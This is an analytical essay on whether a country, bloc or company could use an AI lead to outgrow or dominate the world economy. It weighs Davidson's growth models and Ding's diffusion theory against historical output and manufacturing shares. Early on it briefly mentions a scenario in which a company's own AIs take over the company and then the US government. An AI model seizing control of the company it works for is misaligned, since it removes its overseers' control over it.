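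The same numbers allow a rough test of this. If a project started from nothing and kept every idea it found secret, with no leaks, while everyone else published, it would still need a margin of 300 ideas for conquest.

| Project's share of all new ideas | Time to hoard 300 ideas at 10 times the old pace | At 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 300 years | 30 years |

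A company with a 30 percent share could pull away within a takeoff of a few years if progress were 100 times faster than in the industrial era, but probably not if it were 10 times faster. Leaks would lengthen the time needed, as would rivals finding the same ideas independently. A company with a 1 percent share has no realistic chance by this route, and most companies called leaders in a field have a much smaller share of everything relevant to it, including chips, energy and weapons. But a project that uses its ideas to speed up its own research will increase its share.

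Kokotajlo also thinks that people who compare companies with countries overlook how often small groups have taken control of large ones. He pictures a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs had taken over the company. His precedent is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and ruled it three years later. A reader of Grace's summary had raised the same case, and others answered that Cortés had help from many local rebels and from diseases to which the Spanish were immune. Both sides can be right, but if a small force won by recruiting local allies, its technological lead was only part of the reason, and we can't use the case to work out how many years of lead would be enough.

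### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

In a Forethought essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until everyone else's output was tiny by comparison. He notes that most economists don't expect even artificial general intelligence to speed up growth much.

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. An economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size a century later. Davidson expects this to change once output can buy more workers in the form of AI and robots. In his simplest case there is no trade and no copying between countries, and each country's output follows

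Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is its output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. An economy on this curve grows at a rate of k times its current output, so if it is twice as large it grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and k is 0.0001.

| Year | Larger economy (yearly growth) | Smaller economy (yearly growth) | Larger economy's share |
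| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 (0.6%) | 40 (0.4%) | 60% |
| 100 | 150 (1.5%) | 67 (0.7%) | 69% |
| 150 | 600 (6%) | 100 (1%) | 86% |
| 160 | 1,500 (15%) | 111 (1.1%) | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path, 83 years behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap in output grows even though the gap in time stays constant. The formula gives infinite output in year 167, so it must break down before then, but Davidson's conclusion doesn't depend on infinite output. Suppose two economies are on the same path and one is 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, it is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. That is more than 99 percent of their combined output.

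### Trade, and why half the world economy matters

Davidson then considers trade, which makes each country's growth depend on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the two economies in the table traded so freely that their combined output of 100 set the growth rate of each, both would initially grow 1 percent a year and their shares would stay at 60 and 40.

Cutting off trade would be expensive even for the larger economy. By year 80 it would produce only about 115 without trade, compared with 300 with it, and its share of world output would have risen from 60 to 66 percent. The large gains in share come much later, though faster growth would bring them sooner, so a government that chose this path would have to be very patient and care a great deal about its relative position.

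A country with less than half of world output can't win this way if the others trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter. Under the same formula, starting from a split of 25 to 75, the American share falls to 10 percent by year 100. A country with that prospect also has little bargaining power, because stopping trade would hurt it more than anyone else.

Forethought sees two ways a country could come to produce more than half of world output. One is that the leader in AI might grow past that share before the race begins. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, by Davidson's figures. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the total. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is generous, because a country that starts with 1 percent of the world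 economy, as Britain did, has much more room to grow than one that starts with 25 percent.

The other way is an alliance. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These add up to 50.5 percent, so the alliance would lose its majority if any one member left.

### Self-sufficiency and copying

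No country makes everything it needs. Computer chips depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers in different countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. A country that broke off trade would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson imagines a break that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half the total, and if its output was doubling every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. He thinks the leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

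This answer assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the rest of the world lost only half, each side would be left with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader would no longer have a majority. The leader might well lose more, because other countries could keep trading with each other while it had to replace all of its foreign suppliers at once. In a later discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson granted that a firm like ASML could have a lot of bargaining power, since it might be able to wait six months and deal with the leader's nearest rival instead.

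Davidson finds the objection from copying the hardest to answer. The leader has to discover each new technology, while its followers can buy the product, take it apart and learn from it. Davidson thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build just by publishing a graph of how its o1 model improved with more computing time. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting techniques that already existed, and he expects the same kind of copying to make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world.

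Firms would not, on their own, stop know-how from spreading abroad. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain. German industry also learns how to make robots, which weakens America's relative position, but the seller has no reason to care about that. To prevent it, the state would have to ban the sale or charge the buyer for the knowledge as well as the robot. Davidson thinks most Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included.

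The need for physical production makes it even harder for one country to pull away. Even if American firms had all the best AI, most of the world's workers and factories would be in other countries, and the AI would be far more valuable with them than without. Forethought gives the example of an American AI system that tells German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several AI companies compete to supply the system, the German firms may keep most of the profit.

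Kokotajlo objected to this part of the essay. He argued that people copy at human speed, so if one country's technology is advancing 100 times faster than normal, its products will be obsolete before foreign engineers finish dissecting them. Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. They then disagreed about how good that AI would be. Davidson came to accept that German firms using Chinese AI six months behind the American frontier might be too slow, but he still thought they could catch up if progress in AI software levelled off with years of industrial growth ahead. This disagreement is narrower than the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. It is mostly about whether followers get good AI before or after the leader has built most of the world's new factories.

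### Who would be in the winning bloc

The last objection Davidson considers is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that could be turned against its own members. If 51 of a hundred people, each controlling 1 percent of world output, formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. If everyone can foresee this, they may prefer not to form the first bloc. He thinks the objection fails for a single country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. It may also fail for an alliance with a shared ideology such as democracy, if no part of the alliance could later unite around a similar cause that excludes the rest. AI might also help the members make promises that they could not break.

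Davidson's conclusion therefore has two conditions. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the countries it excludes can trade among themselves and grow faster than it does. It also has to block diffusion, or those countries can stay close to the frontier without doing the research. An alliance of rich democracies could just about meet the first condition today, and has begun to meet the second with export controls on AI chips. But it would have to persuade dozens of governments to turn down profitable sales for years. A small group that had seized power in one country might find it easier to block those sales, particularly if obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would prevent an American-led bloc from passing 90 percent of world output.

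Even an enormous share of output might not bring domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson called this an oversight in the essay, but answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its enemies' weapons eventually. That may be true, but it makes domination depend on a military contest, which his argument was meant to avoid.

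A lead in output might also be temporary. Growth has to stop when technology reaches its physical limits, and followers can then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would have a permanent advantage. Claiming energy in proportion to output would preserve an existing lead without creating a new one. Whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim 90 percent of the energy depends on how large an advantage arriving first would give, which Davidson leaves open.

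### Could a company do it?

A company starts with less than any large country. In Davidson's scenario, one firm automates AI research before its rivals and uses the resulting burst of progress to gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might protect the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. While the monopoly lasts, the firm has nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work.

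A firm with the leading AI would still need factories, machines and robots. Forethought puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. No company could buy that much. Even $1 trillion a year would be more than the American government spends on physical capital. The firm would therefore have to own machines that build more machines, and pass the rest of the world in physical capital before a rival developed AI of the same quality.

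Davidson gives a firm $1 trillion of capital and nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, the firm ends up with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after artificial general intelligence, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime.

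He concludes that a company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world but probably won't. To do so, it would need a monopoly, self-replicating machines and a government that let it continue.

Davidson later added a note saying he had started his analysis at too early a point. The race in physical capital matters most after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when it would be much more capable and might build machines faster. He now finds the scenario more plausible, though he would still bet against it. The version he thought most likely to work had a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps falling. If capital kept doubling monthly, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, or 4 percent of the $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the firm would have to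 double its capital every seventeen days on average.

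## The view that wide use matters more than invention

In Davidson's scenario, a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it keeps its discoveries from spreading. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the most important discoveries spread to other advanced countries anyway. He argues that a country pulls ahead later, when more of its industries learn to use these discoveries than in other countries. He developed this argument to counter an older theory that countries rise by dominating the newest industries.

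### The theory of leading sectors

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry whose early profits are said to lift the country that dominates it. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson explain the rise of great powers this way. In Thompson's account (*Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, 2012), radical inventions arrive in clusters, and a single country, among the most technologically advanced in the world, introduces the industries built on them. For a while it has no serious competitors, so it earns monopoly profits, and its new industries grow fast enough to make up for the slow growth of its old ones. It loses its lead when other countries learn the same techniques.

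The profits also pay for navies and allies. Modelski and Thompson (1996), in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, connect bursts of innovation to major wars. In their account, a leader usually has two bursts. The first makes it the leading power, which unsettles its rivals and makes a great war more likely. The leader tends to win because it can fund a coalition, and it comes out richer while its allies and enemies are exhausted. During the second burst, the others catch up.

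Modelski and Thompson trace this sequence from tenth-century China through Genoa, Venice, Portugal and the Netherlands. Thompson's dates for the industrial era are:

| Lead economy | Leading sectors | Start-up | High growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Cotton, iron | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain | Railways, steam | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electronics | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
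| United States | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 |
| United States (with a question mark) | Information industries | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 |

The theory has some statistical support. Thompson reports that he and Rafael Reuveny found that growth in the leader's new industries drove growth in its whole economy, and that both raised growth in the rest of the world. Faster world growth then slowed the leader's own growth. So the theory can explain why leaders decline as well as why they rise, since their inventions end up enriching their competitors. Gilpin also thought that a state could slow the spread of its technology but not stop it.

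Even in this theory, the lead economy gains much less than world domination. Thompson expects it to become the strongest power in long-distance trade and at sea, with some ability to set the rules there. He thinks the American lead in 1945 was much greater than Portugal's in 1517, but he doesn't call either country hegemonic.

### Ding's alternative

In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, which he later developed into a book, Ding (2021) argues that these writers look at the wrong technologies and the wrong stage of their development. The most important technologies are general-purpose ones, which raise output only after many industries have reorganised around them. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, writes that no country can keep such a technology to itself. But one country may use it in far more of its economy than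 the others do.

The two theories predict different things on three points, which Ding uses as tests.

| | Leading sectors | Ding's theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does the leader gain? | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What gives it the advantage? | Inventing first and earning monopoly profits | Spreading the technology more widely than its rivals |
| Where does the growth come from? | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |

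A modest improvement across many industries can raise total output more than a dramatic improvement in one. If a hypothetical industry makes up 5 percent of the economy and doubles its output with the same workers and machines, total output rises by 5 percent. A technology that raises output by only 10 percent, but in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy, adds 6 percent.

Ding thinks some countries use a technology more widely than others mainly because they train more people to use it. He told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that people give too much credit to heroic inventors such as James Watt and too little to the average engineer. A new general-purpose technology often needs a new branch of engineering, as machinery needed mechanical engineering, electricity needed electrical engineering, and computers needed computer science. The country that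 gains most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary practitioners and keeps them in touch with both scientists and businesses.

Ding tests the theories on three periods: Britain's rise between 1780 and 1840, America's overtaking of Britain between 1870 and 1914, and Japan's challenge to the United States between 1960 and 2000. For each he lists the candidate technologies, follows how they developed in the leading economies, and checks which column of the table fits better. He then looks at how each country trained its engineers. He also considers rival explanations, such as the idea that foreign threats push governments to modernise. He objects that a threat may explain why a government changes its institutions, but not why it picks the right changes.

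Scholars already treated the British and American cases as the classic evidence for leading sectors, and many read Japan's rise the same way. Ding chose these cases partly because a theory is weakened more by failing on its best cases than by failing on obscure ones.

### Britain, 1780–1840

Cotton is the obvious leading sector of the first industrial revolution, and its output surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines for making yarn. But Wellisz reports from the book that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later increases in British productivity, industrial production and income per head.

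Ding gives more weight to iron. Better ways of making and working it allowed British engineers to build machines for one trade after another, and this gradual mechanisation put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. Britain had many mechanics who could install and repair the machines. Some learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people.

The timing fits Ding's theory well. Thompson dates the end of the high-growth phase of cotton and iron to 1792, yet British growth was still slow then, and the gains from steam came decades later. The other two tests are harder to apply because Ding lists both iron and steam in this period as candidate leading sectors and as candidate general-purpose technologies. Deciding between the theories therefore depends on how Britain gained from iron. Profits from selling iron goods that nobody else could make would support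 the older theory, while savings in the many British trades that used iron machines would support Ding's.

He doesn't offer this as a full account of Britain's success. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said he was asking only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

### The United States, 1870–1914

Electricity is the clearest example of countries sharing an invention but using it very differently. Ding found that four leading countries built their first power stations, electric trams and alternating-current systems within nine years of one another. Yet by 1912 the United States was producing more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany, a lead that would hardly show in the dates of invention.

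But electricity can't explain why America overtook Britain. Ding thinks steam and electricity both spread too slowly to have much effect on the changes of leadership usually linked to them. Electric motors were still rare in American factories only a few years before the United States took the lead in Gordon's series.

Ding's explanation is machine tools, the powered lathes, milling machines and drills that cut metal to shape. With accurate enough tools, a factory can make parts so nearly identical that they are interchangeable, and workers no longer have to file each one by hand. This became known as the American system of manufactures, and American firms used it to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. By his figures, the number of machine-tool users in the United States rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, roughly a sixteenfold increase, while the population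 grew about fourfold.

Germany is hard to explain under the older theory. It had outstanding scientists and led the world in chemicals such as synthetic dyes, but it didn't become the most productive economy. Education in general is also hard to credit, because German schools and universities were excellent. Ding argues that the United States was better at training ordinary mechanical engineers. Its land-grant universities, which states founded with the help of federal land, taught practical engineering all over the country rather than at a few elite institutions.

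Supporters of the older theory can dispute how Ding frames the comparison. Thompson credits the steel, chemicals and electronics of this period to the United States, so in his account the country with the leading sectors did become the leader. Ding's evidence counts mainly against versions of the theory in which dominance in chemicals should have made Germany the leader.

Broadberry's finding that American industry was already ahead around 1870 is another difficulty for this view. Better factories may have widened that lead, but the American economy as a whole probably moved ahead partly because people left farming and services improved. Machine tools explain those changes indirectly at best.

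### Japan, 1960–2000

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japanese firms had taken large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and Japan's leading sectors had been growing faster than America's since 1960. A poll late in the decade found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security.

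According to Ding, Japan reached about 90 percent of the American level of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), then stalled in the 1990s. Japan excelled at making computer parts, but its businesses were slower to adopt computers, and the gap widened during that decade. He attributes much of this to a shortage of software engineers. Japan built centres of excellence at certain universities, while the more decentralised American system could add computer science courses at many universities at once. The United States also attracted students and engineers from abroad, while Japan was relatively closed to them.

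Japan is Ding's strongest case against the leading-sector theory, because it seemed to meet all the theory's conditions and still failed to take the lead. The case is weaker evidence for his own theory. In a footnote he grants that there are countless reasons a change of leader might not happen, so showing that Japan lacked wide computer use doesn't prove that this held it back. He also told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy played a part.

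Japan's income per head peaked relative to America's in the first half of the 1990s, before American productivity growth revived in 1996. Computers may therefore better explain why the gap later widened than why Japan stopped catching up.

The political scientist David Kang prefers other explanations in his review for *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of critical essays with a reply from Ding. He argues that Japan had too few people to match the United States in total output, and that it later put up with decades of slow growth because it was unwilling to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Had it grown by 3 percent a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion by the end of that period instead of $6.2 trillion.

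Ding replied that he is interested in countries that combine size with efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real by that standard. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of the American figure and its total output 71 percent. These two figures can't both be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, as Ding points out, so 85 percent of American income per head would give it only about 43 percent of American output. The 71 percent probably comes from converting yen at market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. If so, Kang is right about the measure that matters most for domination. Japan would have needed twice America's income per head to match American output.

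Broader data also complicate Ding's view that Japan was slow to use new technology. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* (Thompson, 2014) combines the use of nine technologies, from steamships and telephones to cars and computers, into a single score. In 1998 Japan scored 1.98, slightly above the average for the United States and similar former British settler colonies (1.86) and above Western Europe (1.77). Ding could fairly answer that computers were the technology that mattered in the 1990s, and that good railways don't make up for a lack of programmers, but his argument would then depend on choosing the right technology.

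### Choosing the cases and the technologies

Ding picked Britain and the United States because each had both a technological revolution and a change of economic leader. Selecting cases by their outcome is a well-known mistake in social science, since it leaves out the times when the same cause didn't produce that outcome. He answers that he wants to trace how a technological revolution leads to a new economic leader, not measure how much it raises the chance of one, and that a random sample of history would consist mostly of periods with neither.

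That is a reasonable defence of a study of mechanisms, but it limits what we can conclude from the study. We can't infer from two successes how often a country uses a new technology more widely than its rivals and still fails to become the leader. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note in the same set of reviews that not every country that excels at spreading technology goes on to dominate.

Ding also considered but excluded Genoa, Venice, Portugal and the Netherlands because he thinks technology contributed little to growth before the industrial revolution, though these states make up much of Modelski and Thompson's evidence. He left out the Soviet Union because it led in neither the new industries nor the general-purpose technologies of its time, so it couldn't help him test one theory against the other. It still illustrates his wider point, because it trained huge numbers of scientists and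 launched the first satellite, but its planned economy was bad at spreading new methods from the laboratory to ordinary factories.

A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a general-purpose technology. Steam engines and electric motors are the standard examples, yet Ding's explanations for the first two changes of leader depend on iron machinery and interchangeable parts. Someone who already knows which country won can look for the technology that country used most and call it general-purpose. Ding reduces this risk by applying the same three tests in every period. His opponents have a similar problem, because they disagree about which sectors were leading. Ding also quotes Modelski and Thompson regretting that they couldn't yet measure how much their chosen sectors contributed to each leader's wealth. Thompson and Reuveny later tried to measure this statistically.

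Daniel Drezner objects that a theory which can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight is of little use for the future. These technologies also take so long to have their effect that by the time a government notices a shift in power, the causes may be decades old. Ding replied that researchers can make reasonable guesses in advance. One method is to search patents for words connected with a technology and count the technical fields those patents come from. A technology that turns up in many fields early on is more likely to prove general-purpose. As for whether politicians can plan so far ahead, Ding thinks his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power, and that acting on the findings is up to them.

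### Is education a cause or a consequence?

Wei and Solingen want Ding to say beforehand which kinds of training should work. Otherwise, a researcher could find some schools in a country where a technology spread and give them the credit. Ding admits that he doesn't specify what separates effective training from ineffective training. Its form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, but he argues that its function is still to give many more people the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. Defining training by its function makes the theory hard to test, since we may learn whether the schools did their job only by seeing whether the technology spread.

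Wider computer use could also lead to more software training, rather than the other way around. When businesses buy computers they need programmers, students notice the salaries, and universities open new departments. Ding's book compares software training and computer use across many countries, which helps to show that the link extends beyond a few great powers. But the two could be correlated whichever came first.

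The order of events is mixed evidence on whether training led to wide use. Congress passed the law behind the land-grant universities in 1862, before most of the growth that Ding wants to explain, but American machine-tool users were already multiplying in the 1850s. The London Mechanics' Institution opened only in 1823, more than halfway through the period of his British case, so institutes of that kind can't have started Britain's mechanisation, though they may well have helped it continue. Most plausibly, training and use encouraged each other, and countries differed in how quickly their schools responded. This fits Ding's suggestion that decentralised education systems adapt faster to new demands.

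### Shared inventions, unequal gains

If Ding is right, a country can gain much more from an invention than others do without keeping it secret. Germany had power stations almost as early as the United States but ended up with less than half as much electricity per head. Hanson relies on evidence that inventions spread quickly between advanced countries, but this is not enough to show that the benefits spread equally. In Ding's view, a government could also keep all its inventions secret and still fall behind a rival that trained more engineers.

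A lead based on wide use is hard to turn into domination, because the leader has no monopoly and its rivals already know the basic techniques. Those rivals can also train engineers and rebuild factories, although that takes much longer than copying a machine. In Ding's two successful cases, the leader became the most productive of several rich countries, all of which kept growing.

The gaps are much larger outside that group. Ding compares great powers with one another and concentrates on how technology spreads within each of them. As Wei and Solingen point out, this leaves open why a leading country lets its technology go abroad and what happens to countries that depend on foreign suppliers. On the second question, Reuveny and Thompson (2008) argue in *Uneven Economic Growth and the World Economy’s North–South Stratification* that bursts of growth start in the lead economy and spread outwards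 unevenly. Thompson's technology scores, which measure each region relative to the others, fit that description. Western Europe rose from 0.11 in 1870 to 1.77 in 1998, while Latin America moved only from −0.47 to −0.36. The lead passed between rich countries, which mostly kept up with one another, but much of the world stayed far behind.

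## How much of the world economy leading countries held

At the height of its lead, around 1870, Britain produced about 9 percent of world output and nearly a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. The United States produced about 27 percent of world output in 1950. No country in the table below reached half of world output, which is roughly the share Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow everyone else. But the combined share of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand passed half before the First World War.

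| Share of world total (%) | Britain | United States | Germany | Japan | China | India | Western Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing, 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 32.8 | 24.5 | 18.2 |
| Manufacturing, 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| Manufacturing, 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 46.2 |
| Manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 53.7 |
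| Manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 53.2 |
| Manufacturing, 2005 | – | 21.8 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 9.5 | – | 24.3 |
| Manufacturing, 2024 | – | 17.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 27.7 | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Output, 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| Output, 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Output, 1870 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 33.1 |
| Output, 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 33.0 |
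| Output, 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 26.2 |
| Output, 1973 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 25.6 |
| Output, 2008 | 2.8 | 18.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 17.1 |
| Output, latest, common prices | – | 14.5 | – | – | 19.9 | 8.7 | – |
| Output, 2025, market exchange rates | 3.4 | 26.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 16.6 | 3.3 | – |

The manufacturing shares up to 1900 come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who published them in 1982, and appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The business software company Cargoson compiled the later shares. In the manufacturing rows, the last column covers Europe except Russia up to 1900 and the European Union after that. "India" means the whole subcontinent in the rows before 1950. The output shares up to 2008 are based on Maddison's estimates.

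### How historians arrive at the shares

For the years before good statistics, Maddison estimated the size of a country's economy by estimating income per head from scattered evidence and multiplying it by an estimate of population. Population affects the result far more, because average income in farming societies probably never rose much above twice what people needed to survive. A country with ten times as many people therefore nearly always had a much larger economy. Maddison puts China's income at $600 per head in 1600, 1700 and 1820, so its rise from 22 to 33 percent of world output between 1700 and 1820 comes entirely from its population, which nearly tripled.

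For the nineteenth century, historians often work backwards from modern data, as Allen did for output per worker, but they can also compare incomes and prices directly in a past year. With perfect data the two methods would agree. According to Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, working backwards makes Britain considerably richer per head than the United States for most of the nineteenth century, but the direct comparisons contradict this. The choice of year for the price comparison also introduces biases. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines these biases for three benchmarks.

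Revisions to estimates of past output can be very large. Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima put Europe's output in 1500 at roughly twice Maddison's figure, though they changed his figure for 1870 much less.

Manufacturing is even harder to measure, because in 1750 people spun, wove and forged by hand, often for their own households. Historians therefore have to rely heavily on assumptions. Those about what people bought in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, by Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014), imply that even in the 1850s the cotton industry outside Britain was nearly five times as large as Britain's, and the true ratio was probably higher.

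Modern shares depend on which prices are used. The American economy produced about $31 trillion in 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output that year at $118 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the American share 26 percent. Purchasing power parity values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. Because goods and services are cheaper in poor countries, this raises world output to $210 trillion and lowers the American share to under 15 percent. China has the largest share on this measure, at 19.9 percent, according to MyInd's *India’s PPP Basis GDP Trend in Global Perspective*. Purchasing power parity better measures how much a country produces, while market rates better measure how much it can buy from others. Maddison's shares use common prices, so the row at market rates doesn't continue his series.

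Differences of a few percentage points before about 1870 therefore mean little. But China and India's combined share of world manufacturing fell from 57 percent in 1750 to 8 percent in 1900, a drop too large for any plausible error in the data to explain.

### How long each leader stayed on top

Britain was probably the world's largest manufacturer for only thirty or forty years, and it took the lead later than its reputation suggests. Bairoch puts Britain's share of world manufacturing in 1860 at 19.9 percent and China's at 19.7, which is a tie given the quality of the data. *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon* (Grübler 1995) places Britain's peak in the 1870s, at nearly a quarter of the world's industrial output. The United States was ahead of Britain by 1900. Germany was too by 1913, with 17.7 percent of world industrial production against Britain's 14.0, according to figures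 in the Modern History Sourcebook.

Britain never had the largest economy. Even in 1870, when its share of world output was highest, China produced almost twice as much and India a third more. Britain led the world in technology but produced less than a tenth of world output because it had only a small fraction of the world's people. The largest share of output in the table is China's 33 percent in 1820, when China had no technological lead over Britain.

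The American lead was much larger and lasted longer. The United States passed China in total output between 1870 and 1913, and its share of world output peaked at 27 percent in 1950. Bairoch put its share of manufacturing at about 45 percent in 1953, the closest any country has come to dominating industrial production. That share owed a good deal to the wartime destruction of factories in Europe and Japan, which were still recovering. The American share of total output fell to 19 percent by 2008, even though American output grew more than sixfold, because output elsewhere grew faster.

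China became the largest manufacturer in 2010 and produced 27.7 percent of the world total in 2024, according to a Chinese Academy of Engineering study reported by CGTN (2025). The United States had been first for at least 110 years. *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM), estimates that China also accounts for almost 30 percent of world investment, up from 6.4 percent in 1992. Investment includes new factories and machines, so its location suggests where future production will be.

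But the Academy still places China in the second tier of manufacturing powers, alongside Germany and Japan, on an index that also covers quality and innovation. China is therefore the largest producer but not the clear technological leader. Germany and Japan led in technology in several industries but never had the largest economy. Japan produced about 8 percent of world output in 1989, when many Americans expected its economy to overtake that of the United States.

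### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

In Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1.1 percent to 9.0 percent. Davidson applies this eightfold rise to today's United States and China. Forethought places the rise "during the industrial revolution", but the 1.1 percent figure is for 1500, nearly three centuries before factories were common.

Davidson's calculation multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is now about 1 to 3. The next table repeats the calculation with different starting dates for Britain's rise.

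| Start of Britain's rise | Britain's share then | Growth in its share by 1870 | US share after the same relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.0-fold | 74% |
| 1600 | 1.8% | 5.0-fold | 64% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.1-fold | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.7-fold | 38% |

Britain's share had already grown about two and a half times by 1700. According to Clark and colleagues' summary of his work, Robert Allen thinks success in overseas trade made Britain prosperous before it had factories, and that the resulting high wages gave employers a reason to invent labour-saving machines. The share grew another 1.8-fold between 1700 and 1820. The first cotton mills opened in this period, but for decades of it there were hardly any. The world economy began to accelerate only after 1820, according to *The Maddison Project* (2024) by GGDC, the Groningen research centre that publishes the data.

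The industrial revolution itself therefore raised Britain's share of world output by between 1.7 and 3.1 times. A rise at the top of that range would give the United States a bare majority of world output, while one at the bottom would leave it with well under half. China, starting from a fifth, would fall short of half in either case. An AI transition could shift output more than steam power did, but Britain's experience gives little reason to expect an eightfold rise.

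Manufacturing is a better example for Davidson. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, and almost all of the rise came after 1800, when the share was still only 4.3 percent. A technological lead can change who makes the world's goods much faster than it changes who has the largest economy, since most people in 1880 still worked in farming and services.

### The group that pulled away

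World output was much more concentrated in a group of countries than in any one of them. Western Europe and its offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 22 percent of world output in 1700 and 25 percent in 1820. Their share rose to 43 percent by 1870, 54 percent by 1913 and 57 percent by 1950. The combined share of world manufacturing held by Europe (including Russia) and the United States rose from 23 percent in 1750 to 86 percent in 1900.

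This change in shares of world output reflects the Great Divergence, and its timing matches the spread of steam power. Western Europe alone gained only about five percentage points between 1500 and 1820, then ten in the next fifty years.

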